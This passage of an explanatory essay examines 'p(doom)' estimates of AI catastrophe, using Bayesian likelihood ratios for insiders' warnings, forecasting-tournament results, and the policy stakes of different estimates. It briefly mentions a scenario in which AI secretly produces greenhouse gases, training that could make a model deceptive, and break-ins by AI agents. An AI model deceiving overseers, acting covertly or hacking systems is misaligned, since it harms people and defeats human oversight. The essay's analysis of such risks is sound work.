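The essay also claims that a p(doom) "can't be wrong about the world" and so contains no information about it. No outcome would prove a 30% estimate wrong, but the same is true of a single 30% forecast of rain. A p(doom) with a deadline can also gain or lose support as time passes. Suppose one person gives a 95% chance of extinction by the end of 2036 and another gives 5%. If people are still here in 2037, that outcome was 19 times as likely on the second person's estimate (95%) as on the first's (5%). The objection is fairest when an estimate has no deadline, as in most rows of Wikipedia's table.

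The Cosmos Institute would prefer researchers to concentrate on claims that an experiment can refute, such as that a certain kind of training will make a model deceptive. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues for examining the routes to disaster. It criticises a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but found extinction plausible if AI secretly made huge amounts of powerful greenhouse gases. The article objects that an AI able to take over that much industry could presumably make more warheads too. RAND may have a good answer, but its study lets critics see which step to dispute, unlike a bare estimate of 15%.

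### What a number adds

Critics of p(doom) compare the figures with well-grounded probabilities, which don't exist for AI. In practice, people who don't give a number usually use a phrase such as "a real possibility", which one listener could take to mean 1% and another 60%. The speaker still has some degree of belief, but listeners can't tell what it is.

One commenter on a LessWrong post that dismissed p(doom) as a "dumb meme" said that many AI safety researchers are cheerful in conversation, so people assume they are optimistic. The researchers call the risk "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. According to the commenter, until someone asks for a number, listeners don't learn that some of these researchers expect AI to kill them and their children.

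Another commenter thought the term's vagueness was easy to deal with, since people can define it whenever they ask or answer the question. The commenter defined it as the chance that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence, and warned that other bad outcomes were also likely. The post's author replied that vague statements are fine as long as people notice they are vague. "I'm worried about AI" obviously leaves a lot out, but "40%" sounds clear even when it isn't. The commenter is right about conversations, where a listener can ask what the speaker means, but the author's worry is more serious for lists because their readers can't ask.

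Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, also defended the question. He agreed that if nearly everyone's estimate were between 10% and 90%, arguing about whether 30% or 70% was closer would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests are outside that range. Some give a figure like 0.1%, and others object to giving a probability. He thinks the answer may contain only about one bit of information, as much as a yes or no, but that this is the best bit to have first because policy views often depend on it. He found the debate between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball much clearer once they had given their very different figures.

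People's policy views could also influence their estimates, since someone who dislikes regulation has a motive to give a low one. Even so, Shapira's defence of the question is convincing for an interview. It is less helpful to people who compile lists, because if only one bit of information matters, most of the differences between the listed estimates are unimportant. A table that sorted people into "under 10%", "10–90%" and "over 90%" would contain nearly everything he finds useful.

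Others accept the judgements but would express them differently. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks it is "very wrong and misguided" to dismiss the risk because the probabilities are subjective. In *How do we make uncertainty usable*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, she suggests trying to produce numbers that society's normal ways of dealing with risk can accept. Lohn (2026) writes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but that policymakers don't have to ask for it as probabilities.

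### How far an insider's 10% should move a reader

People often change their minds because of what someone else thinks. If a builder looks at a ceiling and says that it might come down, most of us would move out of the room without asking for the calculations. An AI researcher's warning can be evidence in the same way, and how strong it is depends on how much more likely the researcher would be to give it if the risk were high than if it were low. This is the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a degree of belief, uses it like this:

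new odds = old odds × P(warning if the risk is high) / P(warning if the risk is low)

Suppose a reader has concluded that a fair reading of all the evidence would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at either 20% or 1%. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the 20% figure is right. Her own p(doom) is therefore 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2.9%.

A safety researcher at an AI company then says that the risk is over 10%, as Evan Hubinger did in September 2026. The reader guesses that 60% of such researchers would say so if the risk were high. She thinks 30% would say so even if it were low, because people who are already worried tend to choose that job. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 30, or 2, so her odds on high risk go from 1:9 to 2:9. That raises her probability of high risk to 18% and her p(doom) to 4.5%.

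A different speaker could have moved her much further, or not at all. All the percentages for the speakers here are invented:

| Who gives the warning | Would say it if the risk is high | Would say it if the risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaigner who would say it whatever the evidence | 90% | 90% | 1 | 2.9% |
| A safety researcher | 60% | 30% | 2 | 4.5% |
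| An engineer who took the job with no strong views on risk | 40% | 8% | 5 | 7.8% |
| A well-known sceptic who has changed sides | 20% | 1% | 20 | 14.1% |

A campaigner who would give the same warning whether the risk was high or low may well be right, but her warning is not evidence of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's points about selection are reasons to think that warnings from safety researchers are also weak evidence. They describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber where a high p(doom) signals commitment, and Isaac King similarly complains that the number has become a badge. A warning is stronger evidence when the speaker loses something by giving it, since people seldom give up a job to repeat something they only half believe.

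How the warning reached the reader also matters. The calculation applies when she had a particular researcher in mind and then learned what that person thought, but reporters look for whoever is most alarmed. With the same 60% and 30%, the chance that at least one of ten researchers gives the warning is over 99.9% if the risk is high and about 97% if it is low. The ratio is only 1.03, so a headline that an unnamed AI insider fears extinction should hardly change her mind.

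She would learn far more from hearing from all ten. If six of them gave the warning, the ratio would be about 7 and her p(doom) would rise to about 9%. If only three did, the ratio would be about 0.16 and her p(doom) would fall to about 1.3%, even though warnings from three insiders would be newsworthy. These results assume that the ten formed their opinions independently. Colleagues' opinions are usually correlated, so the real changes should be smaller.

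A reader can't look up any of these ratios, but the calculation is still useful because it shows what people who dismiss the warnings are assuming. Anyone who thinks insiders' fears are no evidence of risk has to believe that the insiders would be just as frightened if the technology were safe. That is plausible for some people on the lists but hard to believe of all of them.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

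Nobody can check a p(doom) yet, but some shorter-range forecasts about AI can now be checked. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released a paper on the accuracy of forecasts from its 2022 tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers.

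Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened. The first three rows cover tests of language models in mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on the MATH test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on the MMLU test | 7.2% | 25% |
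| Score reached on the QuALITY test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the outcomes are better seen as one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, measured four times. The combined likelihood ratio in the experts' favour is therefore probably much closer to the ratio for a single question than to the figure of about 65 that would apply if the outcomes were independent.

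Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who gives these estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters', because past research found that subject experts forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. The tournament results don't support that preference on AI questions. Across all the resolved questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate.

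But the results don't show that the AI specialists' 3% for extinction is more accurate than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress probably also underestimated the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100. Doubling the superforecasters' estimate of that chance would raise their extinction figure to only about 0.76%, a quarter of the specialists'. The rest of the gap depends on how dangerous powerful AI would be, and no resolved question tested that.

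The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the most accurate forecasters were more or less worried about long-term risks than the others. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about those risks were all close to zero. So forecasters' accuracy gives no reason to favor higher or lower estimates of risk, at least until more questions resolve in 2030.

The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that combining forecasts would help with AI risk. But individual forecasters, expert or not, did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Neither rule would help predict an unprecedented disaster.

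A more worried group has forecast AI progress reasonably well over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, recruited mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

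| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
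| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Most of the worried people's forecasts were about right or too low, which suggests that they don't habitually exaggerate. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. Their clearest overestimate was of how much the public would care. However, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so a full year of results did not favor either group, despite their quite different views of the future.

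The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) describes a plan to identify the members of its standing panel who are most accurate on near-term questions and see what they believe about other topics. The panel's June wave, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covered near-term progress in the length of task that AI systems can complete, which people can check fairly soon.

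AI systems now make such forecasts too. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock, in which they estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes. The smallest would kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds. They put the chance of the largest, the death of 10% of the world's population, at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. If the forecasts of small disasters prove wrong, that might be a reason to doubt the forecasts of large ones.

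AI forecasters may have the same weakness as human forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how much of that skill carries over to unusual ones. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. Many of the most useful questions about AI risk are conditional.

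### When the exact figure matters

Some decisions don't depend on which forecaster is right. With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 17% chance means nearly 1.4 billion. Either risk would justify a large effort at prevention, as Hanania's commenter suggested. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer made a similar argument in New York.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust arguments that multiply a small probability of extinction by the number of people who would die. Even a risk of 0.01% means 800,000 expected deaths, and the total is far larger for people who count everyone who might ever be born. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. If a very small probability can justify almost any policy, it hardly matters that the probability was a guess, and people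 worried about other unlikely disasters could make the same case.

Knowing which estimate is more accurate matters less when a policy is cheap. If outside inspections of AI companies cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, they would save an expected 16 million lives at a risk of 2% and 136 million at 17%, so someone who believed either figure would probably pay for them. A worldwide halt to AI development would have much greater downsides, including lost benefits and restrictions on people's freedom. Someone might support a halt at 17% and oppose it at 2%, so they would need to know which figure was closer. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense over a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. People with a p(doom) of 17% could support most of those policies as a minimum.

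The Cosmos Institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without first agreeing on how likely the next one is. They can start with cheap, easily reversed measures and decide in advance which observable harms would lead them to do more.

### Starting the conversation or avoiding it

Harford lists several reasons people make predictions besides accuracy. Some predictions are small talk, and others get attention or build a reputation, as they did for Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who heavily advertised his predictions that came true.

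Even a correct p(doom) wouldn't help anyone decide whether to prepare for an engineered disease, a cyberattack or a gradual loss of control. Harford retells a story about a forecast with the same limitation. A large maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but hadn't thought seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Harford ends by asking whether the "ritual exchange" of estimates is a good way to start the serious conversations about AI or to avoid them.

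The events of September 2026 are evidence that talk of extinction can both draw attention to AI and distract from more useful questions. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the break-ins by AI agents that summer got a small fraction of the coverage that Coxon's resignation and predictions did, although the break-ins had actually happened. AI is usually a minor issue for the public, and only about half a percent of Americans name it, or computers more generally, as the country's most important problem. Warnings of extinction interested people who had ignored the hacking, and within a month New York's councillors were questioning the companies under oath. But when the council asked for a figure, the complaint about Dwyer's answer distracted from her more useful point about what a company should have to show before it trains a model.

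After getting a number, interviewers can ask which outcome and deadline the speaker has in mind, what evidence would halve the estimate, and what the speaker would do differently if it were halved. On *Doom Debates*, Shapira asks for the figure and then argues with the guest about the reasons. Lists give the figure without the argument, so readers have to follow the link to the interview to judge whether the figure is evidence of risk.
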